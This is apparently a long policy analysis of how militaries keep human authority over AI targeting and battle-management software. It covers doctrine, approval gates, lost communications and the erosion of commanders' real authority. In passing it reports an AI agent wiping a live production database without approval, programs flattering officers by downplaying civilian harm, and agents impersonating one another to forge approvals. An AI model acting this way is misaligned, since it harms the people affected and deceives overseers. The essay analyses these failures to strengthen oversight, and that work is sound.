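Elsewhere the document is more careful, warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their areas, whatever automated tool they use. Commanders would therefore still answer for attacks that software initiated.

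Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is compatible with the new chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. Commanders must normally follow joint doctrine, but the chapter's phrase "may require" is a prediction, not an instruction. The chapter doesn't by itself authorise a commander to use a completely autonomous weapon.

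The statement is less reassuring than it sounds, because "critical operational decisions" could mean the decision to begin a mission, as in Horowitz's example of the aircraft that hunt bombers, or it could mean each attack. The second claim holds only if the official didn't count the Phalanx as an AI technology, since a Phalanx in automatic mode selects and strikes targets. It is reasonable not to call a gun from 1980 AI, but the assurance then covers only AI technologies and not other machines that do the same job.

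The doctrine also uses a different test from the other definitions. In the usual sense, a human is in the loop if the system waits for that person's approval. The test in Directive 3000.09 is who selects the target, and in the new chapter it is who initiates the action. For example, a program might notice a missile launcher unprompted, propose a strike, and wait for an officer's approval. By the usual definition, the officer is in the loop. Under the directive, the weapon that carries out the strike can be semi-autonomous if the officer's approval counts as selecting the target. Under the doctrine's wording, this might already be a system in which AI initiates actions, because the software started the process. That depends on whether the "action" is the proposal or the attack, which the published quotations don't make clear.

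### The overdue revision of the directive

On 5 June 2026 the White House gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. As of early December, no revised directive appears to be public.

The department may have met the deadline with an update that outsiders haven't seen. The President's memorandum requires the Secretary to issue an update but has no clause about publishing it, and the targeting doctrine was in force for about two months before reporters described it. For now, the 2023 definitions are the ones people outside the government can examine.

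An earlier order that requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models may indicate where a revision would go. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets it as implying that the department would reassess its existing restraints. Gallego worried that a "compressed" timetable would leave too little time for analysis, and asked in the letter (Gallego, 2026) whether the department had studied the possibility that adversaries would exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to turn allies against hosting American forces.

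Annual review is itself a large change. Horowitz says Department directives are normally reviewed every ten years. Several years can easily pass between a weapon's approval for development and its approval for use, so the definition that determines whether it needs the second approval could change in the meantime.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, but favours updating the existing definitions over creating new categories. That may be enough for weapons, but it is harder to see how a modest update could cover headquarters software, which is outside the directive's scope.

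### Four arrangements under two labels

The table compares three of the examples Horowitz discusses with a strike that software proposes and an officer must approve. One of the examples is a future air-to-air missile whose AI seeker looks for a target after launch in an area where radio doesn't work.

| Arrangement | Who initiates | Who can stop it | How long they have | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
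| Strike proposed by software | The software makes the proposal; the officer starts the attack by approving it | The officer, by refusing | Until the chance to strike has passed | No attack |
| Missile with an AI seeker | The operator, by launching it | Nobody after launch | Until launch | The missile attacks the target it identifies |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The operator switches on the mode; the gun starts each engagement | The operator, by switching the mode off | Less time than a person needs to deal with each threat | The gun keeps engaging threats |
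| Future aircraft cleared to attack bombers | The commander authorises the mission; the aircraft starts each attack | The commander, if the design allows it and the radio link works | From the sighting of a bomber until the aircraft fires | The aircraft attacks |

By the doctrine's test, the missile has a human in the loop because a person initiates the launch. The proposed strike has one too if the "action" is the attack, but perhaps not if it is the proposal. The officer nevertheless has more control over the strike than the operator has over the missile. If the officer is distracted or has doubts, the strike does not go ahead, whereas an operator who has doubts a second after launching the missile cannot stop it. The missile could also count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, since it picks its own target, even though it has a human in the loop by the doctrine's test.

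The same problem affects "on the loop". The Phalanx operator is on the ship, knows that an attack is under way, and only has to choose whether to leave the automatic mode on. The commander of the aircraft may be hundreds of miles away with an unreliable link, and may have several minutes to consider a single bomber or may get no warning at all. If the link fails, the commander can't supervise the aircraft or intervene, though its official description might not change.

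Horowitz would replace the loop labels for autonomous weapons with language about human judgment and responsibility. He argues that "loop" implies continuous human oversight of each weapon, which even ordinary missiles don't have, and that officials use the word for both the decision to send forces and the decision to fire. He is right that the labels are confusing, but a commander is responsible in all four rows of the table, so responsibility can't distinguish a strike that needs an officer's approval from one that nobody can call off.

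The best reason to keep the labels is that, in their usual sense, they mark the difference in the last column. If the human doesn't respond, the attack can't go ahead when the human is in the loop, but it can when the human is on the loop. Soldiers and the public can understand that without a glossary. But the labels only work if officials keep to the usual sense, and the new doctrine has already moved away from it. Even in their usual sense, the labels don't give the time available, so a contract or an order would have to state it separately.

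The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz treats as an exception to his advice, uses "human in the loop" more narrowly, for specific decisions by the President. It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because those actions include informing the President, the commitment extends to critical advice, which Directive 3000.09 mostly does not cover.

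## How system designs separate permission from connection and recommendation

Engineers building a system have to decide when the program checks for an officer's approval, what it checks, and what it does if there is no approval. Labels such as "in the loop" don't help much with these decisions. The published designs are easier to compare after a small example of how coordinating software chooses a plan.

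### Choosing the best permitted plan

Software that matches units to tasks typically begins by discarding pairings that can't work, perhaps because the unit is out of range or carries the wrong munition. It gives every remaining pairing a score, s(i,j), for how well unit i would do task j, and then looks for the combination with the highest total. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. If x(i,j) is 1 when the plan gives task j to unit i, and 0 when it doesn't, the software tries to

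maximise Σ s(i,j) x(i,j), summed over all units i and tasks j,

with at most one task per unit (Σ x(i,j) ≤ 1 over the tasks j, for each unit) and at most one unit per task (Σ x(i,j) ≤ 1 over the units i, for each task).

Suppose three units are available for two tasks, with these scores:

| Unit | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | Infeasible | 0.4 |

The best plan sends A to task 1 and B to task 2, for a total of 1.4. Two plans tie for second place at 1.3: A on task 1 with C on task 2, and B on task 1 with A on task 2.

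Now suppose that nobody has given A's commander authority for task 1. A is just as close to the task as before, the network still reaches it, and its score is still 0.9. But both plans that put A on task 1 are now ruled out, so the best permitted plan is B on task 1 with A on task 2, which scores 1.3. One of the excluded plans scores higher, and only the permission check rules it out.

Engineers can write the permission check into the formula. Let p(i,j) be 1 if someone with the authority to permit the pairing has done so, and 0 otherwise, and require that x(i,j) ≤ p(i,j). A missing permission then removes a pairing from the calculation just as infeasibility does, but the remedies differ. C can't do task 1 until it moves or rearms, while A could start a minute after a superior grants the authority. If the program displays both as a blank cell, an officer can't tell which one could be fixed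 by asking a superior.

Software can subtract a penalty from the score of any pairing that lacks permission, but permission is then only a preference if a high enough score can outweigh the penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, the plan that puts A on task 1 and B on task 2 still totals 1.35, more than the alternative's 1.3, so the software recommends it. Any penalty below 0.1 fails in this example, and a penalty that is large enough today may be too small after somebody rescales the scores.

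A careful design would check permission twice, before ranking the plans and again just before sending the task. If the software checks only after finding the 1.4 plan, removing the forbidden pairing leaves B on task 2, worth 0.5, and nobody on task 1. It then has to run the calculation again to find the 1.3 plan. If it checks only at the start, it could miss a commander withdrawing permission between the calculation and the order.

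Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, wants optimisation algorithms to pair weapons with targets in the Army's targeting cycle. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that doctrine must specify when a human has to intervene. He also suggests that better pairing could eliminate errors that people introduce when vetting targets. That seems too hopeful, because the algorithms don't check whether the tasks they are given are correct, so they would still assign the best unit to a mistaken target.

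Crifasi draws on a study in the *Naval Engineers Journal* that rejected two machine-learning methods, random forests and generative adversarial networks, because their targeting solutions couldn't be explained. He considers this a legal problem as well as a technical one, since commanders must judge military necessity and proportionality. The assignment calculation is easy to explain, and anyone can check the example above by hand, but the scores are harder to assess. If an opaque model produced the 0.9, the officer can verify that the plan has the highest total and still not know whether A is the better choice.

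### Approval gates in published designs

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Brazil's navy, army and air force. A commander, analyst or staff officer makes a request, and a coordinating agent divides it into subtasks for specialised agents, each of which can use only the tools and data its role requires. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect. The agents may suggest repositioning a unit or changing a ship's course, but the architecture excludes autonomous kinetic or offensive action.

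What an agent may see and do depends on how the forces employ it:

| Employment | Access | What the agent may do | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive logistics, financial and maintenance data | Query data, write reports and analyses | People act on the reports; the agent takes no action that directly affects operational systems |
| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level planning data | Produce analyses and scenarios | General officers and the Ministry of Defence decide |
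| Operational | Command data for a whole theatre | Correlate information and propose courses of action | The operational commander approves |
| Tactical | Sensor data from one platform or unit, possibly live | Issue alerts and suggestions | A person directly controls any effect on weapons |

In this scheme, more access doesn't give an agent more freedom to act. The tactical agent may see live sensor data but can only alert and suggest, while the agent that handles maintenance records has the most autonomy.

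Braga and colleagues also want every instruction to come from an authenticated source within the chain of command, with a full log for later audit. Without authentication, an attacker could get past an approval gate by forging the approval. Braga and colleagues cite research on systems of communicating agents in which attacks, including one agent impersonating another, succeeded up to 100% of the time when the implementation lacked adequate safeguards.

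Authentication establishes who sent an instruction, but not whether the sender may give it. In the example, even if the software confirmed beyond doubt that A's commander had logged in, that commander would still have no authority for task 1. The gate therefore needs an up-to-date record of who may approve what. The Brazilian design supplies part of this record by naming the operational commander as the approver at the operational level. It also calls for an explicit list of the points where approval is mandatory.

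The design has no prototype yet. Braga and colleagues propose testing one in a simulated joint exercise, where they would measure, among other things, how long people take to approve recommendations and how often they override them. They group both measures under "human-oversight cost". That label is odd for approval time, because a ten-second approval may be fast only because nobody checked the recommendation.

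In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) are more concerned with suppliers. They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control over how it uses AI in decisions, including which version of a model it runs, what the model may be used for, and who gives final approval for an action. A supplier that updates a model could change which option the system ranks first without changing anyone's permissions. Wei and Shu therefore propose that the state treat commercial models as replaceable parts and own the software that routes requests, applies limits, keeps logs and authorises action.

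They call the phrase "human in the loop" too thin, because a person can be present somewhere in the process without having much control over it. They propose four properties instead:

- **Contestability:** authorised staff can reject or override an output without breaking the workflow. An officer who refuses to send A to task 1 should get the 1.3 plan next, rather than an error message.
- **Traceability:** staff can see which model and version, which data and which rules shaped the output.
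- **Escalation:** ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review.
- **No self-execution:** an output can't directly trigger an attack, or any other coercive or strategically consequential action.

The ban on self-execution most clearly separates recommendation from permission. The models produce structured outputs rather than executable commands, and only an authorised person or body can turn an output into an operational decision. The ban also makes the system easier to inspect, because an auditor can look for any path that lets a recommendation reach a weapon without approval.

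Escalation is harder to build, since the software has to recognise an ambiguous case. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt, in a chapter on commanding autonomous weapons, describes a ground robot whose sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence, when the enemy has only put out cardboard wheels. A rule that escalates low-confidence cases would miss this one. Escalating every strike would catch it, but would also send many routine cases to senior officers.

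Wei and Shu's authorisation layer requires "designated human or institutional approval", and the word "institutional" leaves a loophole. A ministry could claim that a program it owns and runs supplies the institution's approval, in which case the layer would no longer require a person's approval. Australian doctrine avoids this problem by giving command only to individuals.

Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual rather than experimental. They withhold the algorithms of their underlying framework, the Energetic Paradigm, as trade secrets, and the paper lists an institute of the same name as an affiliation. These are reasons to be a little wary of the paper as an endorsement of the framework, but the four properties don't depend on that framework.

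A military can also withhold permission from a machine that is technically able to act without it. Tan gives the example of US company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission cycle by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator must decide whether the drone attacks or aborts, which puts a human in the loop. Tan attributes this restriction to both system design and operating procedure. A commander can change a procedure by order, without any engineer altering the drone.

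### What is public about Agent Network

The Brazilian design and Wei and Shu's framework show what engineers could build. The Pentagon has begun to field a system, but it has published much less about how permission works in it.

The Department of War announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. According to its release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the project's AI agents will give commanders options "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The release names two companies: Palantir, the data-analysis firm behind the Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents.

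ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes Maven as a single interface in which users can identify targets, weigh possible responses and track the results. The Joint Staff and the combatant commands already use it, and Stanley, who heads the CDAO, says it has replaced six to ten separate IT systems. He wants a "golden thread" that connects sensor data to decisions. This would save a lot of retyping, but it would also remove some of the gaps between systems where an officer used to have to stop and hand something over. Engineers would need to deliberately build in any pause that commanders still want.

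The department says that Agent Network, like its AI in general, doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The release doesn't describe a permission check, name the rank of officer who must approve an option, or explain what happens after approval. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reported that the project would keep people in "supervisory roles" and start with military decision-making and predictive targeting. A supervisor could approve every step, or watch and intervene occasionally.

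The CDAO describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". This can be consistent with the promise about strikes, because execution includes steps such as sending an approved task to a unit and checking the result. But that scope goes beyond writing briefings, and the public statements don't establish where the system's agents must stop and wait.

The missing permission in the example is a realistic problem because three combatant commands are partners. If agents could search for units across all three, the best match for a Pacific task might belong to European Command, and a Pacific commander couldn't use that unit without the Secretary's direction.

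Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quoted a defence intelligence security official who was enthusiastic about letting people in the department build their own agents but thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The official does not work directly on Agent Network. If hundreds of staff build agents, it is hard to rely on each of them to write a correct permission check. A common gate that every agent must pass before sending a task would be more dependable. MeriTalk reports that the department wants to offer agents through a common network so that units don't build stand-alone tools, and this network would at least provide a place for such a gate.

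Illia Pashkov, who runs SINT Labs, told Defense One about a business whose agent wiped a live production database. The agent evidently had enough access to delete the data, but that access did not mean anyone had approved the deletion. Pashkov thinks the danger comes from a confident agent with no limits, no log and no person "who owns the call".

MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reported that the command is building AI agents to run, defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop". His staff review the agents' work and decide, task by task, what an agent may do alone and what a human should still check. They plan to expand the agents' autonomy gradually as the agents prove themselves.

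This is a sensible way to extend permission because it ties each step to a particular task and to observed performance. It also means today's assurance is designed to be temporary. Eubank's account gives no threshold for removing the human check, such as an error rate or a number of trials, so outsiders can't judge how cautious the process is.

### When an edge node loses contact

An approval gate works only if the machine can reach the person who approves. In war, the enemy will try to break that link, usually by jamming. Suppose unit A is a drone on its way to task 2, which its commander has permitted, and the link fails. The designers must have decided beforehand whether the drone stops, seeks approval from a local commander, or continues under limits that someone has already approved.

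Stopping when communications fail is the easiest choice to defend, since the machine then does only what someone has approved. The 2012 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required something close to this. Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms had to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not choose and attack targets that no authorised operator had selected. They didn't have to abandon a target that an operator had already chosen. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leads to much the same result, because a weapon that goes on to choose its own targets no longer meets it.

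Tan describes a weapon that fits this rule. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small munition that circles before diving on its target, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link. The machine was completing an attack the operator had already chosen, but the operator could no longer call it off.

Stopping also carries risks. If every drone halts when it loses contact, an enemy with a good jammer can halt the whole force. A drone that lands may be captured, and a defensive gun that stops firing leaves the crew exposed. Wei and Shu make a similar point about losing access to a supplier's model. They say a system that shuts down may be safer than one that carries on without checks, but it is "strategically brittle" if nothing can take its place.

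Falling back to a local commander keeps a person involved. An infantry officer near the drone may still have a working short-range radio and may see things that headquarters can't. But being within radio range doesn't give the officer authority over the drone, just as the network didn't give A's commander authority over task 1. Somebody must have delegated that authority beforehand, set its limits, and specified when it takes effect, for example after the link to headquarters has been down for five minutes.

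That kind of condition is hard to apply in practice. Headquarters may believe the link is working while the drone has registered it as lost, so two officers could each think they are in charge. The designers need a rule for whose order prevails and another for handing authority back. The local officer may also not know about friendly troops or civilians beyond the next ridge. A submarine drone, or an aircraft deep in enemy territory, may have no local commander.

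Of the three, only continuing under limits approved in advance lets a machine carry on without anyone in contact. Devitt proposes a formal document, called an advance control directive, that would govern what an autonomous system may do during a specified period when people can't communicate with it or intervene. Her less controversial examples include torpedoes sent to disable a ship and robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. She doesn't endorse any particular autonomous weapon, but argues that if using one is justified, a directive should set out the justification.

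To prepare a directive, the commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down events too fast for people to follow and speed up those too slow to hold their attention. They would use these sessions to specify which decisions the machine may take, the conditions that trigger them and the order of its actions. The directive would also describe the machine, the terrain and weather it suits, the authorised missions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. Higher commanders would need to understand every directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for it.

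In the field, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, carry out the authorised actions, and record them for the commander to review when contact returns. Devitt also wants commanders to plan for inaction. For example, if an autonomous vessel on a secret mission comes across a stranded ship with Australian citizens aboard, someone should already have decided whether it may reveal its position to help.

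Devitt borrowed the idea from advance care directives, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. They have been used since the 1970s, but she acknowledges that a large body of evidence fails to link them to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that earlier conversations didn't cover. She warns militaries to take this poor record seriously.

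She replies that machines are easier to bind than people because engineers can restrict them to a few functions and they won't reconsider the agreement. That is reassuring as long as the directive fits the situation. When it doesn't, a doctor or relative can notice that the patient would never have wanted it followed, but a machine that can't depart from its instructions will carry them out anyway. And unlike the patient, the people an attack might harm never agreed to the directive.

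The quality of the information behind the approval also matters. In medicine, misleading or insufficient information can undermine a directive's validity. Devitt similarly argues that commanders can't be morally responsible for approving future actions if they received only some of the relevant facts. A commander's signature on an advance control directive would therefore be weak evidence of real approval if the commander had never seen the machine fail in a test.

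Even a well-informed approval can stop applying when circumstances change. In Tan's example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt them one by one, even inside the area the brigade set. Tan thinks hunting them this way would arguably break the chain of human judgment. If the drones then violated the law of war, Tan thinks it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack could be held responsible.

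A reasonable test is whether the facts that mattered to the approval still hold. In Tan's case, it matters whether these are the same tanks, because the commander approved an attack on one formation, not on every tank in the district. But even if they are the same tanks, the approval has lapsed if they have moved from an open field into a village, because the estimate of civilian harm no longer applies and nobody has weighed a new one.

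If no person is there to apply this test, the directive has to turn those facts into limits that the drones can measure. It might permit attacks on up to eight tanks, inside a marked square of ground, for 40 minutes, as long as most of them remain together and no buildings stand within 200 metres. A drone can easily keep time and can usually determine its position, although an enemy who jams its radio may well jam satellite navigation too. Recognising the same eight tanks after they have scattered is much harder, and a map of buildings won't show a family sheltering in a ditch.

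Once a drone reaches one of these limits, it has to stop or find a local commander with the authority to approve a new action. If the limits are strict, the tanks could end the attack just by driving apart. Loose limits could turn permission to strike a single formation into permission to attack any tank the drones come across. The commander has to choose between these risks before the launch, without knowing how the tanks will react.

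## Whether a system that only recommends can still decide in practice

A drone that hunts tanks out of radio contact acts alone within limits that somebody approved, but most coordinating software only makes recommendations, which an officer approves or refuses. The right to refuse gives the officer formal authority, but she may rarely be in a position to choose anything other than what the software recommends. Economists studied this problem in business firms long before AI could draw up a target list, and their model fits a military headquarters fairly well with a few changes.

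### How an adviser without authority can end up deciding

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, note that shareholders have limited control over a company's directors, that top executives may dominate those directors, and that the executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole attribute this gap between formal and real authority to differences in information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

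In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the adviser) face several possible projects that look alike. At least one is so bad that neither of them would pick blindly. With probability E, the principal learns enough to choose for herself, and with probability e, the agent finds an option he considers good. If the principal has learned enough, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent has, she accepts his proposal. If neither has, they choose no project. The agent's proposal therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − E)e, which is his real authority.

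Now make the principal a commander whose adviser finds an option nine times out of ten, so that e = 0.9:

| What happens | Time to check (E = 0.8) | Little time (E = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| The commander chooses for herself | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| The adviser's proposal goes through | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Nothing happens | 0.02 | 0.09 |

She has the same formal authority in both columns and could refuse every proposal. In the right-hand column, accepting is her best choice given how little she knows, so she isn't being careless.

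How much this harms the commander depends on how often she and the adviser want the same thing. In a simple version of the model, α is the probability that they have the same favourite option, and the commander gets her favourite with probability E + (1 − E)eα. When she has little time, that probability is 0.83 if α is 0.9, but only 0.34 if α is 0.3. The adviser's real authority is 0.81 in both cases, so an adviser can make most of the decisions and do little harm if the two want similar enough things.

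The model also assumes that an option the adviser likes is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. That's reasonable for a company choosing products, but it fails badly in war. Suppose a good strike is worth 1 to the commander and a strike on the wrong building is worth −20. If she can't check a proposal, she should accept it only when the chance that it's right is above 95%. At 90% she loses 1.1 on average by accepting, so she should refuse. A commander who keeps approving such proposals unchecked isn't behaving like the sensible principal in the model.

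Aghion and Tirole also describe a variant in which one project would harm the principal, so she withholds approval until the agent gives her verifiable evidence that the proposed project isn't the harmful one. A targeting officer could similarly refuse to approve any strike without a current image of the building. She would keep control over the mistake that matters most, though she still wouldn't know whether the strike was the best one available.

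Time pressure weakens a superior's check on recommendations. In a version of Aghion and Tirole's model where the principal starts investigating only after the proposal arrives, the faster the opportunity expires, the less investigation is worth doing. If she trusts the agent enough, she approves without investigating. Aghion and Tirole compare this with thesis examiners who get involved only once the thesis is finished and are then more or less forced to accept it. A commander who first hears of a target when the approval request appears has the same problem.

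### What changes when the adviser is software

The agent in the model wants things for himself, such as perks, a better career or less work. Software has no such interests, so part of the model does not apply to it. A human adviser puts less effort into finding options if he expects his boss to overrule him, which gives a firm a reason to leave him alone. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm in their model always overloads its managers, because a boss with too much to do can credibly promise not to interfere. A program searches just as hard however often officers overrule it, so overloading the commander who supervises it brings no such benefit.

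A human adviser whose aims differ a lot from the boss's may also withhold information, since a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule him. A program has no such motive, but its designers may not have given officers a way to see what information it used.

The principal's side of the model still applies. Her gain from checking is proportional to 1 − αe, so it shrinks as the adviser improves. If α is 0.9 and engineers improve a program from e = 0.5 to e = 0.9, the gain falls from 0.55 to 0.19, or by about two thirds. A sensible commander would respond by checking less, even with no automation bias. Better software thus gains real authority both because it finds an option more often and because its users have less reason to look for their own.

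With no interests involved, α measures how well the program's scoring fits the commander's purpose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways the fit can be unintentionally poor. Training may accidentally reward a program for favouring low-value targets that are easy to confirm. A program rewarded for following doctrine may do poorly against an enemy who fights irregularly. Another may tell officers what they want to hear, for example by playing down likely civilian harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced AI models, and that the same could plausibly happen in military use. The tendency to please is especially awkward here because the officer mistakes the program's agreement with her for a high α.

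Saying that software holds real authority is also a little strange, because in the model the agent gets the outcome he prefers, and a program doesn't prefer anything in the way he does. The people who chose its training data and scoring rules had preferences, but they may never have heard of the operation. It is sometimes most accurate to say that the commander has lost real authority over a choice and nobody in particular has gained it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a commander who wants to stop rocket fire is losing control if faulty rankings keep sending her aircraft to empty launch sites.

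### Choosing the sources and the short list

So far, E has described how much the commander learns. Software can also affect what information is available to her. In the naval scenario from Richard and colleagues, for example, it chooses which sensors to query. If it fails to detect a gap in the shared picture, it sends no query and the officers get no warning. It also passes its own inferences from one watch to the next along with the sightings, without marking the difference. If it infers on Monday that a contact is a fishing boat, that inference could look like an established fact by Wednesday.

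An officer who checks a recommendation against the shared picture may learn very little, even if she spends as long on it as the commander with E = 0.8, because the same program may have produced both. To check independently, she needs information the program didn't select or summarise, which she could get by calling a patrol that can see the road.

The short list works differently, because the commander can know everything about the options on it and still miss the best one. Suppose 40 plans are feasible and the software displays three. It has excluded the other 37 before she sees anything. If it picked the three at random, they would include her favourite of the 40 only 7.5% of the time. A decent ranking should do far better, but if it includes her favourite 70% of the time, studying the three displayed plans more carefully cannot raise that figure. She would have to ask for other plans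 or work one out herself.

How much the commander decides also depends on how much the displayed plans differ. The three highest-scoring plans could be the same air strike flown by three types of aircraft. The commander then chooses only the aircraft, because the ranking has already excluded a ground attack or waiting a day. Designers could reserve one place on the list for the best plan of a different kind, and show why the software rejected the plans it left out. "Do nothing" probably deserves a permanent place too, since it is the option most likely to be left off a list of actions.

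This kind of influence is hard to detect afterwards, because a log will usually record that the commander picked plan two, and perhaps nothing about plan 31. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect to be rejected. The count can also be the same for a commander who has handed over most of her decisions and one who has kept most of them. If a commander checks 10% of proposals, rejects a tenth of those and approves the rest, she rejects 1% overall. If another checks 80%, and the software is good enough that she rejects only about one in 80 of those, she also rejects 1% overall. Richard and colleagues similarly note that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine. They want forces to document the reasons for each rejection, which would help,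 but somebody would also have to record what officers looked at before they approved.

### The view that software is only a tool

Many officers and lawyers would say that none of this transfers any authority. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) provides an economic argument for their view. It asserts that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. The paper is about organisations in general, and military law does let commanders delegate. But the point about overturning decisions applies even more strongly to software, which a commander can ignore or switch off without hurting anyone's career.

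Supporters of this view can add that commanders have always depended on information that someone else selected, such as a staff's shortlist or a map that left out most of what was on the ground, and nobody concludes from this that the map was in command. *Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission", and a program has no human will to express.

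The tool view also has the practical benefit of making it harder for an officer to say afterwards that the computer decided. This fits the legal duties commanders already have.

This account of formal authority seems correct, but the comparison with staffs does not answer the worry about influence. Aghion and Tirole built their model to describe human subordinates, and a staff that prepares options for a hurried commander clearly has real authority without formal authority. Someone who says that the software is just like a staff has therefore accepted, perhaps without intending to, that it can decide things in practice.

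The comparison with maps is weaker, because a printed map leaves out the same things for everyone who uses it, and officers learn in training what those are. A ranking program makes a new selection for each problem, so its user may not know what it left out.

Staffs also do some checking that nobody lists as a task. Richard and colleagues describe planning software that assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each agent produces a sound plan, but the plans may assume different timetables or different positions for the same forces. Officers coordinating the plans in person could notice the conflict. If a program merges the plans instead, the commander may receive a neat combined plan that still contains it. She keeps her full formal authority but has one fewer chance to discover the conflict.

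### The view that authority erodes

In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano, two researchers at the US National Defense University, argue that a commander's position weakens as software does more. At first the software gathers data, and the commander's judgment is easy to see. Then it ranks and frames the options before she sees them, and the pace of operations leaves her less time to think about them. With still more autonomy, people exercise their authority mainly when they design and authorise the system. Responsibility spreads among designers, commanders and operators until it is hard to say whose decision a strike was.

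The best point is that if commanders judge an attack's effects using the same data systems that supported the decision, they infer the outcome instead of observing it. Suppose the software lists an empty warehouse as a weapons store, an aircraft destroys it, and the software records one weapons store destroyed. The error then counts as evidence of success, and the next ranking may build on it. Even an alert officer could miss this, so the argument doesn't depend on people becoming lazy or trusting.

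The rest of Annett and Giordano's argument is less well supported. They say that the shift has measurable effects on how people think, but report no measurements. In the second part of *Losing the Loop* (2026), they say that early use in intelligence and surveillance has already been shown to narrow options, but name no case. They also say that Directive 3000.09 requires human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems, which overstates the directive's standard of appropriate human judgment.

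The reply about maps and staffs is strongest here, because a claim of erosion needs a baseline. The right baseline is a commander who had a large human staff and already approved many things she hadn't examined. If her staff's real authority was 0.81, and software takes over its work with the same e while she checks as much as before, she has lost no authority. The influence has moved from her officers to the software and the people who built it. If the software saves her enough time to raise E from 0.1 to 0.8, its real authority drops to 0.18 and she gains influence.

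A commander might also use the time that faster software saves to approve more strikes. If she used to spend 15 minutes on each of four proposals an hour, she could now get 20 an hour and spend three minutes on each. Richard and colleagues expect something like this where the workload depends on how fast the software produces proposals rather than on the size of the staff. Her control over the decisions could then plausibly erode, but this would result from how commanders use the software, and a headquarters could choose to use it differently.

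Annett and Giordano's point about responsibility is more convincing. A commander can question staff officers and hold them to account, but when their influence moves to software, the software's designers are usually not present. Annett and Giordano would require human checkpoints at set levels of escalation, outputs that officers can inspect, and decision logs that others can audit. These measures are sensible, but Annett and Giordano's definition of meaningful human involvement accepts "upstream design authority" as an alternative to overriding an output at the point of decision. A system in which people made all their decisions at the design stage could satisfy that definition, and such a system is close to what they are worried about.

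### Proposals to delegate openly

If machines are going to make some of the decisions anyway, a military could acknowledge this and put the limits in writing. Salmond and colleagues at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group suggest this for operations in computer networks, where attacks can move too fast for people to follow. They imagine a set of machine "nodes", each with a bounded area of responsibility. People would give each node its goals and the scope of its authority in a form a machine can interpret. The nodes would then plan and carry out operations, monitor the results and divide the work among themselves.

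Salmond and colleagues call the "deliberate delegation of authority, responsibility and competency" to machines a necessary and perhaps confronting implication, if people choose to take this path. They add that anyone who runs a machine control system has already ceded authority to it. In this sense, even a thermostat has authority over a boiler, so "authority" means little more than permission to operate, which falls far short of command. Responsibility is even harder to delegate, because a node cannot be held to account.

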